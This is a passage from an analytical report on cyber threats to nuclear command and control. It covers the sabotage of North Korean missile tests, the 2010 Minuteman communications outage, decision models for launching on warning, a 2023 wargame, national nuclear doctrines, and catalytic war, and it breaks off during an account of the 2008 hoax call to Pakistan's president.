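In June 1980, staff quickly recognised that the data were false, but confusion followed while they searched for the source. Hart and Goldwater later asked whether the same staff could have dealt with a real attack that began after stray or erroneous data had appeared. The Department of Defense memorandum records Brown's related worry that repeated false alarms might lead people to ignore a real one.

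A warning centre can prepare for both a false alarm and a real attack by splitting the work. One team looks for the fault or intruder, while another disregards the first alarm and keeps watching the independent sensors. Exercises should sometimes simulate a real attack after a proven intrusion, because staff who have only practised with false alarms may learn to stop looking for an attack once they have found a hacker.

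## Missile sabotage and doubt about one's own forces

An intruder can also target the missiles themselves. Left-of-launch operations use cyber sabotage, jamming and other means to try to stop a missile before launch or just as it lifts off. If such an operation succeeds, leaders may order a launch and find that their missiles don't work. Even a rumour of an operation can make leaders doubt missiles that do work.

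### The campaign against North Korea's missiles

The best-known public account is a March 2017 New York Times investigation by William Broad and David Sanger. *Trump inherits a secret cyberwar against North Korean missile program* (2017), the Anchorage Daily News reprint, reports that President Obama ordered the Pentagon in early 2014 to step up cyber and electronic strikes on North Korea's missile programme, to wreck test launches in their first seconds. Obama had concluded that conventional missile defences couldn't protect the United States, since interceptors had failed in 56 per cent of their flight tests. His predecessor, George W. Bush, had already expanded efforts to slip defective parts into the North Korean supply chain.

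Many North Korean missiles then exploded, broke up or veered off course. The newspaper's main evidence was the 88 per cent test failure rate of the Musudan, an intermediate-range missile. It wrote that "by most accounts" the American programme had added to the failures, but it agreed to withhold details of how the programme had done so. It also quoted sceptics, who blamed manufacturing errors and incompetence.

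The 88 per cent figure represents seven failures in eight tests, all in 2016. The National Interest's *Is the Pentagon Hacking North Korea's Missiles?* contrasts it with a 13 per cent failure rate for the Soviet missile on which the Musudan is based. If each Musudan had also had a 13 per cent chance of failing, the chance of at least seven failures in eight tests would have been about 1 in 225,000.

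But new missiles fail far more often than established ones. *How to Hack and Not Hack a Missile* (2017), published by 38 North, a website that specialises in North Korea, notes that America's first Atlas missile exploded in mid-air and that four of the next six flights also failed. At that rate, a run as bad as the Musudan's would happen by chance more than a quarter of the time. Such a run would be even more likely if one uncorrected fault ruined several tests. 38 North thinks political pressure led the North Koreans to retest before they had investigated earlier failures.

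*Is the US Really Blowing Up North Korea's Missiles?* (Lewis, 2017) reports that 51 of the 66 missiles North Korea had launched since the start of 2014 succeeded, and that 12 of the 15 failures involved four new systems. The older Scud and Nodong missiles, which North Korea planned to use against American forces in South Korea and Japan, worked well. This undermines the idea that sabotage was bringing down North Korean missiles in general. It is weaker evidence against sabotage of the Musudan, because a saboteur trying to stop North Korea from building longer-range missiles would probably concentrate on new designs.

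Lewis attributes only five failures to the Musudan, probably because he leaves out two tests in October 2016 that the American and South Korean militaries identified as Musudans. Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance's *N. Korea's failed missile tests could have involved KN-08* reports that he wasn't convinced, because the burn marks at the launch site were much bigger than those from earlier Musudan tests. Leaving out both tests would lower the failure rate only to five in six.

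Other analysts questioned whether hackers could have caused the failures. Schiller and Hayes (2017), in *Could Cyber Attacks Defeat North Korean Missile Tests?*, point out that Scuds use a mechanical guidance system with no software to attack. The Musudan may too, if it kept the 1960s Soviet design. If it had a modern system, attackers would have needed to know its software and find a way to insert their own code. Sabotage with defective parts would still be possible in either case, because a weak metal component can fail whatever guidance system the missile uses.

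38 North considers factories and test computers more plausible targets. A saboteur could alter a computer-controlled machine tool so that it makes slightly faulty parts, or falsify test results so that engineers approve a bad design. The faulty parts might show up only as slow progress in ground tests, and the false results might even look like a series of successful flights. Explosions on the launch pad would serve a saboteur poorly because they happen in front of the engineers' cameras. Engineers can protect themselves by measuring finished parts with separate instruments and checking flight data against radar and film.

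Later accounts give stronger evidence that a sabotage programme existed than that it succeeded. O'Donnell's *U.S. anti-missile cyber defense could be less effective than claimed* cites Bob Woodward's book *Fear*, which describes cyberattacks on command, control, telemetry and guidance systems before and during North Korean test launches. Woodward called their success rate "mixed". Chatham House's *The Destabilizing Danger of Cyberattacks on Missile Systems* (2019) still considered it unclear whether the operations had worked or were mainly a bluff. The World Economic Forum's version of the article (2019) adds that the United States had since carried out cyberattacks on Iranian weapons systems to prevent missile launches.

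North Korea launched its first intercontinental missile in July 2017, four months after the Times investigation, and has since tested solid-fuelled ones. Sabotage therefore didn't stop the programme, though it may have delayed it. None of these accounts identifies a missile that an American operation brought down.

### Gartzke and Lindsay's argument

Gartzke and Lindsay (2016) argue in *Thermonuclear Cyberwar* that sabotage could make war more likely if it succeeds without the victim's knowledge. They reason that war is costly, so two states that agree about how a war would end can usually find a settlement that both prefer. States that disagree about the balance of power are more likely to fight.

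Nuclear weapons reduce that disagreement because a state can show them off without making them much less effective. A rival that has studied a missile still can't be sure of stopping it. The Soviet Union paraded its missiles through Red Square, and each superpower let the other's satellites observe its bases.

Cyber operations, by contrast, are hard to use as threats because a victim that learns of a flaw can repair it. Evidence detailed enough to convince the victim would also help it fix the flaw, while a vague warning would sound like a bluff. Gartzke and Lindsay call this the cyber commitment problem.

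If a state secretly disables its rival's missiles and the two countries then enter a crisis, the attacker is willing to fight because it expects little retaliation. The rival still trusts its missiles and expects the attacker to back down.

Some invented numbers show how this could lead to war. Suppose the rival gains 10 points if the attacker backs down, loses 5 if it backs down itself and loses 100 if there is a war. If q is the chance that the attacker will fight, standing firm is worth:

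10(1 − q) − 100q = 10 − 110q

This is better than losing 5 points as long as q is below about 14 per cent. A rival that trusts its missiles might put q at 5 per cent and stand firm, when q is actually close to 100 per cent. It would back down if it knew about the sabotage, but the attacker can't tell the rival without risking the advantage.

The attacker may also be wrong. If it thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of disabling each of 20 missiles, and the results are independent, it should still expect an 88 per cent chance that at least one missile will work. A flaw common to all 20 might disable them together, but a single update could also restore them all, perhaps without the attacker noticing.

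The attacker also has a reason to act quickly. Gartzke and Lindsay make this point about Canopy Wing, the Cold War plan to degrade Soviet command. A temporary communications failure would have achieved little by itself, because the Soviet Union would have recovered and expected an attack. The plan made sense mainly as preparation for a strike, which would have had to follow at once.

Many analysts worry more about sabotage that the victim discovers than about secret sabotage, because the victim might use its remaining weapons before losing them. Gartzke and Lindsay accept that this could happen, but think discovery might also persuade the victim to compromise. If the sabotage stays secret, the victim doesn't know that its forces have been weakened.

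The argument is a deduction, and the paper doesn't identify a crisis in which this happened. It also assumes that nuclear forces are fairly transparent, although submarines and mobile missiles survive by hiding, a limit Gartzke and Lindsay acknowledge. The scenario requires an attacker confident enough in its sabotage to risk nuclear war, and Lindsay's later work on how difficult such operations are makes that confidence seem less likely.

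### When the victim suspects sabotage

In autumn 2016, months before the Times published its findings, North Korea's leader, Kim Jong Un, reportedly ordered an investigation into American sabotage. A government that suspects sabotage may distrust even the missiles that work.

An adversary can encourage such distrust without any technical success. Schiller and Hayes wondered whether somebody had leaked the story to the Times to spread paranoia and cause purges in the missile programme, though they also suggested other motives, such as influencing policy in Washington. Chatham House argues that belief in the attacks undermines North Korea's confidence whether or not they worked. The South China Morning Post noted that the United States could be interfering with anything from guidance to the supply chain, and that Kim cannot be certain.

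A bluff of this kind takes little effort, but the bluffer can't control how the victim responds. The victim may search for faults, as the bluffer hopes, or build more missiles.

### The 2010 outage in Wyoming

Shortly before 2 a.m. on 23 October 2010, launch crews at F.E. Warren Air Force Base lost contact with 50 Minuteman III missiles, a ninth of the United States' land-based force. The loss of contact gave the country its own reason to ask whether someone had interfered with its missiles. VICE News' *The plan to make America's nukes great again could go horribly wrong*, which draws on Air Force records and transcripts, quotes an officer telling a support centre that the crew had "no idea what's happening right now".

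The outage lasted about 45 minutes. Security staff used cameras to check that the missiles were still in their silos, and physical inspections of all 50 sites took several more hours (Cronk, 2010, *No Significant Threat From Missile Communication Glitch, Officials Say*).

The cause was a circuit card that a maintenance worker had installed about ten hours earlier and that had come loose by a sixteenth of an inch. *Assessing Priorities towards Achieving Dependable and Secure Computing* (Borja, 2020) explains that five launch control centres took turns using a shared communication channel, and that the loose card made one centre transmit out of turn, which jammed the channel for all five.

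Officials played down the danger. Voice of America's *US Investigates Nuclear Missile Incident* (2010) quotes a Pentagon spokesman as saying that command and control was never lost. An airborne launch centre could still have sent an order to the missiles, and the Federation of American Scientists' *Nonsense about New START and ICBMs* adds that the bombers and submarines were unaffected.

But the airborne backup also created a risk. The ground centres normally block launch commands from the air, and Borja notes that they couldn't do so during the outage. To exploit this, an attacker would still have had to reproduce a valid launch command.

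Officials ruled out an attack before they knew what had caused the outage. According to an early Atlantic report quoted in emptywheel's *We've Never Lost Complete Command and Control and Functionality of 50 ICBMs* (2010), the military suspected a broken underground cable and didn't believe the outage was malicious, because hacking the system was "next to impossible". They were right about this outage, but the same reasoning would have led them to rule out an attack even if a hacker had caused it.

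### The reviews

Several investigations followed. Roosevelt's *Command Closes In On Root Cause of October Nuke Incident* reports that Air Force Global Strike Command, which runs the missiles, set up an Operations Review Board. Scully's *Probe Into ICBM Glitch To Take Months* describes a longer inquiry that included the Joint Staff and Strategic Command.

Investigators found that similar faults had interrupted communications twice in 1998. Engineers had recommended changes then, but the Air Force never made some of them, and its 2010 investigation concluded that those changes might have prevented or shortened the outage. In 2011 the Air Force spent more than $10 million on equipment to detect jamming of the channel, new software, and hardware to hold the cards in place.

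Obama also ordered a study of whether hackers could get into the missile force. The resulting 88-page report, Red Domino, dates from December 2011 and is still secret. Robert Morris, a retired colonel who co-wrote it, told VICE News that "everything came back clean". Bruce Blair gave a different account in a 2017 article, reprinted by Gulf News as *Why nuclear weapons can be hacked*. Officials involved in the investigation had told him that it found weaknesses, including internet connections through which hackers could have shut down the missiles' guidance systems, which would have taken days or weeks to repair.

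Outsiders can't tell which account is right. Morris knew the report firsthand but had his own work to defend, while Blair again relied on unnamed officials. Neither man claimed that investigators had found an intruder.

### Why a clean search leaves doubt

Finding the loose card was reassuring because engineers could see the gap, explain how it jammed the channel and point to similar past faults. A search for malicious software that finds nothing is much less reassuring.

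Suppose officials think there is a 20 per cent chance that an intruder has planted a hidden flaw in their missiles. A search would find the flaw 70 per cent of the time if it existed, and it finds nothing. The chance that the flaw exists is then:

(0.2 × 0.3) / (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 7%

A second, equally good search would reduce this to about 2 per cent, but only if it was truly independent of the first.

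Repairing a flaw doesn't remove the doubt either, because officials may not know what the intruder did beforehand. The intruder could have left another way in, or copied designs that would help in a later attack. The computers that engineers use to test the repair may also be compromised.

If each of 50 missiles had an independent 7 per cent chance of failing, about 46 would work on average, and a planner could allow for the loss. But a flaw shared by all 50 could leave none working, an example of common-cause failure.

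### How governments could respond

A government could spread its missiles out, buy more of them or replace some with a different type. The table compares these choices, assuming that each type has a 7 per cent chance of a hidden flaw that disables every missile of that type.

| Force | Chance that hidden flaws disable every missile |
|---|---|
| 50 identical missiles at one base | 7% |
| 50 identical missiles at many sites | 7% |
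| 100 identical missiles | 7% |
| 25 missiles each of two types, with no shared parts or suppliers | 0.5% |

Dispersing missiles protects them from bombs but not from a flaw built into them, and it may make them more dependent on communications. Submarines and bombers help against such a flaw because they are different kinds of weapon, though they could still share a supplier or a command network with the missiles.

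Larger arsenals help if the sabotage affects only some missiles, such as those from one factory, but they are a poor remedy for a flaw that all the missiles share. A rival will also see the extra missiles without knowing that its enemy bought them because it doubted the ones it had.

*Replacement* removes a suspect part but brings in new software and suppliers. VICE News gives the example of Britain's Royal Navy, which put a customised version of Windows XP on its missile submarines a few years before Microsoft ended security updates for it in 2014. Keeping old equipment isn't automatically safer. Borja cites American tests of decades-old military systems that many believed were immune to modern cyberattacks. Later upgrades, which the original security plans hadn't covered, had opened possible routes for attack.

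Manual backups don't depend on the suspect software. In 2010 the guards could inspect the silos while the crews' screens were useless. A mechanical switch in each silo could also prevent an unauthorised launch, but Borja estimates that sending teams to reverse such measures would take minutes to hours. These measures face the usual conflict between "always" and "never", because they would make an accidental or malicious launch less likely but delay a genuine one.

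The Anchorage Daily News reprint cites strategists who want all nuclear systems off limits to cyberattack, because a state that thought it could secretly disable a rival's forces might be tempted to strike first. Blair wanted rival states to agree on such a ban. The reprint also quotes experts who warn that American attacks on North Korea might encourage Russia and China to target American missiles.

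Nobody can easily check whether a rival is keeping a promise to stay out of nuclear systems. Lindsay thinks cyber arms control lacks credibility because it requires states that rely on deception to promise not to deceive. A government can still order its own agencies to stay out, which lowers the risk of an accident or a miscalculation on its own side. It would give up a possible but unreliable way of stopping an enemy's missiles.

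### What would restore confidence

The best evidence is a specific cause that engineers can reproduce. If removing a part stops the fault and putting it back makes the fault return, they have good reason to blame that part. They still have to determine whether someone tampered with it and whether other missiles have the same fault.

Realistic tests also help. Borja describes simulated launches in which American crews test the electronics of missiles in their silos up to the point of ignition. Flight tests go further, but they are expensive and therefore few. If ten missiles chosen at random all flew successfully, engineers could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the failure rate was below about 26 per cent. The flights could also miss a flaw that takes effect only in a real launch. Engineers can reduce that risk by making the tests as realistic as possible and having a separate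 team rebuild the software from protected source code.

A successful test is much less convincing if the only evidence comes from computers that an intruder could have reached. Radar, cameras and inspection of the impact area can confirm the result independently. Security scans that find nothing, official assurances and a rival's promise of restraint may calm the public, but they give engineers little reason to change their estimate of how likely the missiles are to work.

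A government must also convince its rival that its missiles work, since deterrence depends on what the rival believes. Public flight tests can convince both countries, but a secret repair reassures only the country that made it. If the rival planted the flaw and doesn't know about the repair, it may enter the next crisis believing the missiles are still disabled. Gartzke and Lindsay therefore want governments to make nuclear forces more transparent, but publishing the details of a repair could show the next intruder where to look.

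## Whether fear of compromise leads to hair-trigger postures

Repairing a command system takes time, and a government that fears losing control of its forces in a crisis may want a faster remedy. It could arrange to launch sooner, or to launch without the people and communication links it no longer trusts. Analysts often call such arrangements hair-trigger postures, but the term covers several different choices.

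A leader who fears losing command of the forces has a reason to launch on warning, which means retaliating before the incoming warheads land. If the leader waits, explosions or an intruder might cut off contact with the forces before the order can go out. The leader still makes the decision, but based only on the warning.

Predelegation means giving subordinates authority in advance to use nuclear weapons under stated conditions, so that retaliation doesn't depend on a working link to the leader. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) notes that American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan delegated launch authority in various circumstances. The drawback is that more people could wrongly decide that the conditions applied. If each of ten commanders independently had a 1-in-1,000 chance of making that mistake in a crisis, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 1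 per cent.

Automation gives some or all of that decision to a machine. The Soviet Union came closest to full automation with Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. Once someone switched it on, it used radiation, seismic and air-pressure sensors to look for signs of a nuclear explosion on Soviet territory. If it found them, it checked whether it could still communicate with the leadership. If it couldn't, it passed launch authority to an officer in a protected bunker. A hacker who only cut communications would not have triggered this transfer, and the officer still had to act before any launch.

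A first strike differs from the other three because no attack is under way. A government that expects a war, and expects to lose command when it begins, might attack while it still can. Ashton Carter warned in 1987 that frightened superpowers might "take seriously the need to strike first", and *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) quotes the passage as an example of practitioners' concern about threats to NC3. Analysts call this pressure "use it or lose it". Chatham House objects that escalation is a choice, and that a state's survival may not depend on the survival of its nuclear forces.

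Enabling subordinates to retaliate later can reduce the pressure on a leader to launch on warning or strike first, but it also increases the risk of an accidental or mistaken launch.

### A rule for launching on warning

A simple calculation shows how fear of losing command could change a leader's decision. Suppose an alarm has signaled an attack, and the leader can launch at once or wait until it is clear whether the attack is real. Let p be the probability the leader assigns to the attack being real, C the harm from a mistaken launch, V the value of retaliating against a real attack, and q the chance that the leader loses the ability to retaliate by waiting.

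If the attack is real, launching at once secures V, while waiting secures it only with probability 1 − q. Launching at once is therefore worth qV more on average. If there is no attack, launching costs C and waiting costs nothing. Launching is the better choice when:

pqV > (1 − p)C, or p > C/(C + qV)

If C and V are equal and q is 0.1, the leader should launch only if p is above 0.91. If q is 0.9, the threshold falls to 0.53, so a leader who expects to lose command would launch on much weaker evidence.

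These values are invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that C equals V. A mistaken launch would start a nuclear war, while retaliation can't undo an attack. Many leaders would therefore put C far above V, and fear of compromise would then change the threshold much less.

| Cost of a mistaken launch | Threshold if q = 0.1 | Threshold if q = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| Equal to V | 0.91 | 0.53 |
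| 10 times V | 0.99 | 0.92 |
| 100 times V | 0.999 | 0.991 |

Suspected spoofing has the opposite effect, because it lowers p. In the earlier example with two sensors, a double alarm meant a 99 per cent chance of attack if the sensors' errors were independent, but only 49 per cent if a spoof could deceive both. The next table combines those figures with the rule, again with C equal to V.

| What the leader distrusts | Belief in the attack (p) | Threshold | Better choice |
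|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.99 | 0.91 | Launch |
| Only the links to the forces | 0.99 | 0.53 | Launch |
| Only the sensors | 0.49 | 0.91 | Wait |
| Both | 0.49 | 0.53 | Wait |

In this example, a leader who fears that hackers have compromised the whole system is less ready to launch than one who trusts it. The most dangerous combination is confidence in the warning and fear for the communications, because the leader will then launch on weaker evidence. If the double alarm implied only a 70 per cent chance of attack, such a leader would launch, while one who trusted the whole system would wait.

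In a real intrusion, discovering that someone has cut the links may raise p as well as q, because an enemy preparing a strike has good reason to attack the links first.

The rule also assumes that the weapons would work if the leader launched now. If the leader thinks there is an even chance that an intruder has already disabled them, launching at once gains only half as much, and with q at 0.9 the threshold rises from 0.53 to 0.69. Distrusting their own forces can therefore encourage leaders to wait.

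### The 2023 wargame

The calculation can't show how people would behave. To study this, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer ran the same fictional crisis many times, with 580 players in 115 teams. They held the games online and at places including universities, military colleges and a nuclear weapons laboratory.

Each team of four to six players acted as the cabinet of "Our State", choosing roles such as head of state and defence minister. Its neighbour, "Other State", was equally strong, and both had nuclear weapons on land, at sea and in the air. In the first scenario, Other State stirred up an uprising in a semi-autonomous region of Our State, declared the region its own and threatened to defend it by any means, including nuclear weapons. In the second, Other State invaded Our State, mobilised its nuclear forces and was considering using them first.

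The researchers randomly assigned each team to one of four conditions. Some teams had a cyber exploit, which gave them access to Other State's NC3 and would probably stop it from launching nuclear weapons for an unknown length of time. Some had a vulnerability, meaning that, according to intelligence reports, Other State could do the same to them. Some had both, and a control group had neither. Each team then wrote a plan, choosing from 16 types of action and explaining its aims. Players also answered a survey individually.

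| Condition | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Used the exploit, second scenario | Used nuclear weapons, second scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exploit only | 41% | 82% | 21% |
| Exploit and vulnerability | 38% | 92% | 11% |
| Vulnerability only | 28% | n/a | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | n/a | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first scenario. In the second, 9 per cent did, all of which had an exploit. Four-fifths of teams put their nuclear forces on alert in the second scenario, including almost 90 per cent of those with an exploit. Teams with only a vulnerability were the least likely to do so.

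The vulnerability by itself encouraged restraint. Among players whose teams had only a vulnerability, 60 per cent in the first scenario and 48 per cent in the second said it had made them more cautious about nuclear weapons. No team cited fear of the vulnerability in its plan as a reason to use nuclear weapons. One player explained that the team "thought NC3 might be compromised", and another doubted that the country's nuclear deterrent was real. These players responded much like the leader in the calculation who suspects that the weapons have already stopped working.

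Having the exploit made teams bolder. In the second scenario, 43 teams described a counterforce campaign, meaning an attack on the enemy's nuclear forces, and 39 of them included a cyberattack on NC3. One team that had only an exploit planned to hack Other State's command system, destroy its nuclear weapons with conventional strikes and then compel it to surrender. This is close to the danger Gartzke and Lindsay deduced, that a state with a temporary secret advantage is tempted to act before losing it. Players also tended to see hacking as less escalatory than bombing because it was covert.

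Players trusted the exploit more than its description justified. The researchers described the exploit and the vulnerability in almost the same words, with similar uncertainties. Yet many vulnerable teams planned to patch their own systems, although they had been told it was unclear how to do so. Just over 30 per cent of the teams without an exploit still included one in their plans for the second scenario.

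The vulnerability pushed some teams towards predelegation or automation. One team that had both an exploit and a vulnerability authorised lower-level commanders to retaliate after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on NC3, and planned to tell Other State. A team with only a vulnerability planned to emphasise "dead hand orders" to its forces. Such teams hoped Other State would see no point in attacking their command system. But under the first team's rule, a cyberattack that killed nobody could lead to a nuclear launch, and so could a fault that looked like a cyberattack, such as the loose circuit card in Wyoming.

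In the game, fear of compromise made teams reluctant to use nuclear weapons immediately, but it also led some to adopt arrangements that could cause a launch later. Schneider and colleagues say that many teams did so, but they give examples rather than a count, so it is hard to tell how strong this second effect was.

### What the game leaves untested

The vulnerability threatened to block launches but did not falsify warnings, so in the decision rule it raised q and left p unchanged. Neither scenario included an alarm of incoming missiles, so the teams were deciding whether to use nuclear weapons first, not whether to launch on warning. Their restraint is evidence against the "use it or lose it" argument for a first strike. We can infer little from it about how a leader would respond to a screen showing 200 missiles after hearing that it may have been hacked.

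The researchers deliberately made both cyber capabilities extreme. They acknowledge that such an exploit is unlikely to exist unless a state has a highly centralised command system with very few backups. Using extreme capabilities strengthens the finding about vulnerability, because teams that didn't strike first under such a severe threat would probably not do so under a milder one. But it weakens the finding about exploits, because a real commander would have a less reliable tool and might be less bold with it.

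Teams also faced no live opponent and made only one set of decisions in each scenario. Teams that attacked therefore never suffered retaliation, and vulnerable teams never watched their links fail one after another, which is when the pressure to launch would probably be greatest. Schneider and colleagues were partly reassured because many players wrote plans of the form "if they do this, we will do that", as if the crisis would continue.

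Only nine of the 97 teams in the second scenario used nuclear weapons, so the gap between 21 and 11 per cent could easily be chance. The contrast between teams with and without an exploit is more reliable. All nine had an exploit, which would happen only about once in 500 times if half of the teams had one and it made no difference.

The players were not national leaders, although the online participants included a former head of state. About 71 per cent were American, and only 16 per cent described themselves as nuclear experts. The two countries were also evenly matched, so the game provides no evidence about a weak state facing a strong one, where fear of losing command may be strongest. In *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, Schneider suggests that a state like North Korea might need only "a small nudge" about the vulnerability of its command system to strike first.

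### Official doctrine on attacks against command

Some governments threaten the response that the vulnerable teams avoided. The Russian Foreign Ministry's English text of *Fundamentals of State Policy of the Russian Federation on Nuclear Deterrence* (2024), a doctrine the president approved that November, lists five conditions that make nuclear use possible. One is an adversary's action against critical state or military infrastructure whose loss "would disrupt response actions by nuclear forces". This wording is broad enough to include cyber operations, though it doesn't mention them.

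Another condition is "reliable data" that ballistic missiles are attacking Russia or its allies. The two conditions correspond roughly to the two sides of the decision rule. Russia reserves the right to respond when an adversary threatens its ability to retaliate (a high q), but it requires good evidence of an attack (a high p) before launching on warning. The doctrine doesn't define "reliable", so it is unclear how Russian officers would treat a warning from a network they believed was compromised.

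None of the five conditions obliges Russia to launch. The president decides whether to launch, and the doctrine calls for centralised command over nuclear use, which is the opposite of predelegation, at least on paper. The doctrine is also meant to keep adversaries uncertain about the scale, time and place of any nuclear use, so some of its vagueness is probably deliberate.

The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review similarly warned that the United States might consider using nuclear weapons in response to some non-nuclear attacks, including those on nuclear command and warning systems.

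A North Korean law of September 2022 requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately", under a plan decided in advance, if a hostile attack endangers the command system, according to the Arms Control Association's *North Korea Passes Nuclear Law*. *North Korea States It Will Never Give Up Nuclear Weapons*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, reports that the law also allows nuclear use when an attack on the nuclear command body is imminent.

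"Automatically" needn't mean that a computer launches the missiles, since officers could carry out the plan. But a person or machine must decide that an attack has endangered the command system, and a fault or intrusion could make that very hard to judge. *Comparing North Korea's Nuclear Forces Policy Laws*, published by the Asia-Pacific policy network APLN, argues that the clause greatly increases the risk of nuclear use through accident or miscalculation.

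North Korea has since made delegation possible too. Cole's *North Korea drops new constitution* (2026) reports that the government put a revised constitution online in November 2026 that expands Kim Jong Un's authority over nuclear forces. The Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea's Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime's Strategic Posture* (2026) had earlier quoted the new text as allowing Kim to delegate that authority to the state's nuclear command organisation. It describes this as North Korea's first mention of nuclear delegation, but says it is unclear whether Kim would delegate in practice. 38 North's *Through a Glass, A Little Less Darkly* (2022) explains that Kim's wish for an arsenal that is ready for use conflicts with his highly personal system of rule.

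Fear of losing command probably influenced these changes, but the main fear seems to be of missiles rather than hackers. The Institute for the Study of War points to South Korean plans for precision strikes on North Korea's leadership and launchers, and to mobile forces that could lose contact with the centre in wartime. North Korea is thus reasonable evidence that governments loosen control in response to threats against command, but weak evidence that cyber threats alone would have this effect.

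These doctrines conflict less with the wargame's results than they appear to. Governments publish threats hoping never to carry them out, and the team that planned to tell Other State about its predelegation hoped the same. A leader who had approved such a threat might still hold back in a real crisis, as the vulnerable teams did. North Korea's law leaves less opportunity to reconsider if Kim is dead or out of contact and his officers follow the plan.

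A government may also automate its launch system to make its threats more credible, whether or not it fears compromise. Schwartz and Horowitz surveyed British Members of Parliament and members of the public about an imagined Russian invasion of Estonia, in which Russia warned other countries not to help Estonia. Respondents found explicit nuclear threats more credible than vague ones. The surveys also found some evidence, though inconsistent, that an automated launch system made a threat more credible than human control did. The public thought automation made accidental nuclear use more likely, but the MPs did not. The surveys measured how people react to such threats, so they can't show that a leader would accept the danger of building the system.

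### Pledges, decision time and survivable communications

A pledge not to attack NC3 would address both the victim's fear and the attacker's temptation. Schneider and colleagues think such a norm would be impossible to verify and hard to agree on, because states value effective exploits too highly. Their results support the second point. In the second scenario, 92 per cent of the teams that knew they were vulnerable themselves still used their exploit. But in the first scenario, teams with both an exploit and a vulnerability used the exploit about half as often as teams with an exploit alone. Shared vulnerability may therefore support a pledge in peacetime or a mild crisis, but not when war seems close.

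Governments would also have to agree on what the pledge covers. A ban on attacking any system that nuclear and conventional forces share would protect much of an enemy's conventional war effort, so military planners would resist it. Limiting the ban to purely nuclear systems would make it easier to accept but leave the shared ones exposed. Spying is a further difficulty, because an intruder who can read a command network may also be able to disrupt it, and the victim can't easily tell which the intruder intends.

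A pledge could still give two rivals a reason to talk when one finds an intruder. But it would do little to change the decision rule, because a cautious planner would estimate q from what the adversary can do, not from what it has promised. It might even make a discovered intrusion more alarming, since the victim would know the other side had broken its word.

More decision time helps only if staff can check the warning before the leader loses the ability to respond. Governments can gain time by detecting launches earlier, checking warnings faster or being prepared to retaliate after an attack has landed. But extra minutes of missile warning help little against an intruder who could cut communication links at any moment, because the leader doesn't know how much time is left.

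Survivable communications address that problem by lowering q. If an attacker has a 50 per cent chance of cutting any one route to the forces, and C equals V, the launch threshold with a single route is 0.67. With four independent routes, the chance of losing them all is about 6 per cent, and the threshold rises to 0.94. A flaw common to all four would remove most of this benefit.

Schneider and colleagues recommend this approach. It costs money but doesn't require a rival's cooperation. It also weakens the case for predelegation, because the leader is more likely to be able to reach the forces. And it could discourage attackers, since uncertainty tended to make players cautious. But some teams invented exploits, so a rival may believe it can disable a command system however well it is built. Exercises in which forces visibly receive orders with the main links switched off might help change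 that belief.

A government that decides to predelegate anyway can reduce the danger through the conditions it sets for launch. Dead Hand required evidence of a nuclear explosion as well as silence from the leadership, whereas the team in the wargame let its commanders launch after a successful attack on NC3 alone. Requiring both signs would prevent an intruder or a loose circuit card from meeting the conditions just by cutting off the leader.

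## Third parties who try to set two states at war

A third party might disable a state's command system or fake a warning in the hope that the state will blame a nuclear-armed rival and the two will go to war. Strategists call this catalytic war, after the catalyst that sets off a chemical reaction and is left unchanged.

### The Cold War idea

The original worry was that a small or new nuclear power would start a war between the United States and the Soviet Union. Péczeli (2023), in *How do non-state entities taking actions in a crisis or conflict impact*, a Lawrence Livermore laboratory paper, credits the concept to Kobe (1962), in *A theory of catalytic war*. Others, including the economist Thomas Schelling, were already discussing the danger. Schelling (1960), in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, examined the plot of the novel *On the Beach*, in which a bomb of unknown origin falls on Tel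 Aviv, Britain and the United States make a show of force at Cairo, Egypt bombs Washington, and the United States retaliates against Russia. In the text that Air & Space Forces Magazine (1960) reprinted, Schelling suggests that war may start too easily in this plot, because the novelist also supplied false alarms, misunderstandings and two large countries that were planning a war anyway.

No catalytic nuclear war has happened, and many scholars doubted that any government would try to start one. Péczeli explains that a plotter could expect severe retaliation if the victims identified it, and that better early warning and direct links between Washington and Moscow made success less likely.

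### What a third party would need

A plot of this kind has four requirements:

- a false event that both sides notice
- a culprit whom each side finds plausible
- a crisis that makes the event believable
- too little time to check

Modern War Institute's *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, by the political scientist James Johnson, describes the purest case, a false-flag operation. The third party attacks both states and disguises its role so that each blames the other.

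A third party may need to deceive only one of the two states. If that state puts its aircraft on alert, its rival sees real aircraft preparing for war and may respond in kind. Exposing the original lie may not calm the rival at that point, because it is reacting to a real alert.

Johnson imagines someone flooding the internet with false satellite images of one country's mobile missile launchers on the move, prompting its rival to strike first. The rival could check the images against those from its own satellites, but a government that has no satellites, or can't get a clear view in time, is easier to deceive.

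### States and non-state groups

A state is more likely than a non-state group to have the skills for a technical deception, such as corrupting a rival's warning data, but it could lose its territory and government if the victims trace the operation. In the NTI interview *The Big Hack’s Nuclear Implications*, the British scholar Andrew Futter finds it hard to see why the most sophisticated hackers, who work for states, would want to cause a nuclear launch. A state might still provoke a quarrel between two rivals and then lose control of it. It could also hire hackers, as in a fictional scenario by Johnson and Krabill, but it would have to trust them to keep quiet.

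Some non-state groups would welcome the chaos, and threats to their survival may not deter them. Their main obstacle is getting into NC3, so Péczeli thinks they would more plausibly spread false information during an existing crisis.

Governments can try to deter states that help such groups. After the September 2001 attacks, the Bush administration said it would hold fully accountable any state that helped terrorists acquire weapons of mass destruction. That threat does not deter someone who can act without a state sponsor, using only a telephone.

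### The call to Pakistan's president, November 2008

On 26 November 2008, gunmen from a Pakistan-based militant group began a series of attacks in Mumbai. Two days later, a caller claiming to be India's foreign minister, Pranab Mukherjee, threatened Pakistan's president, Asif Ali Zardari, with military action. The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that the president's staff had put the call through without the usual checks. Pakistan's air force went on its highest alert and flew patrols with live ammunition. Officials talked of moving tens of thousands of troops from the Afghan border to the Indian one.

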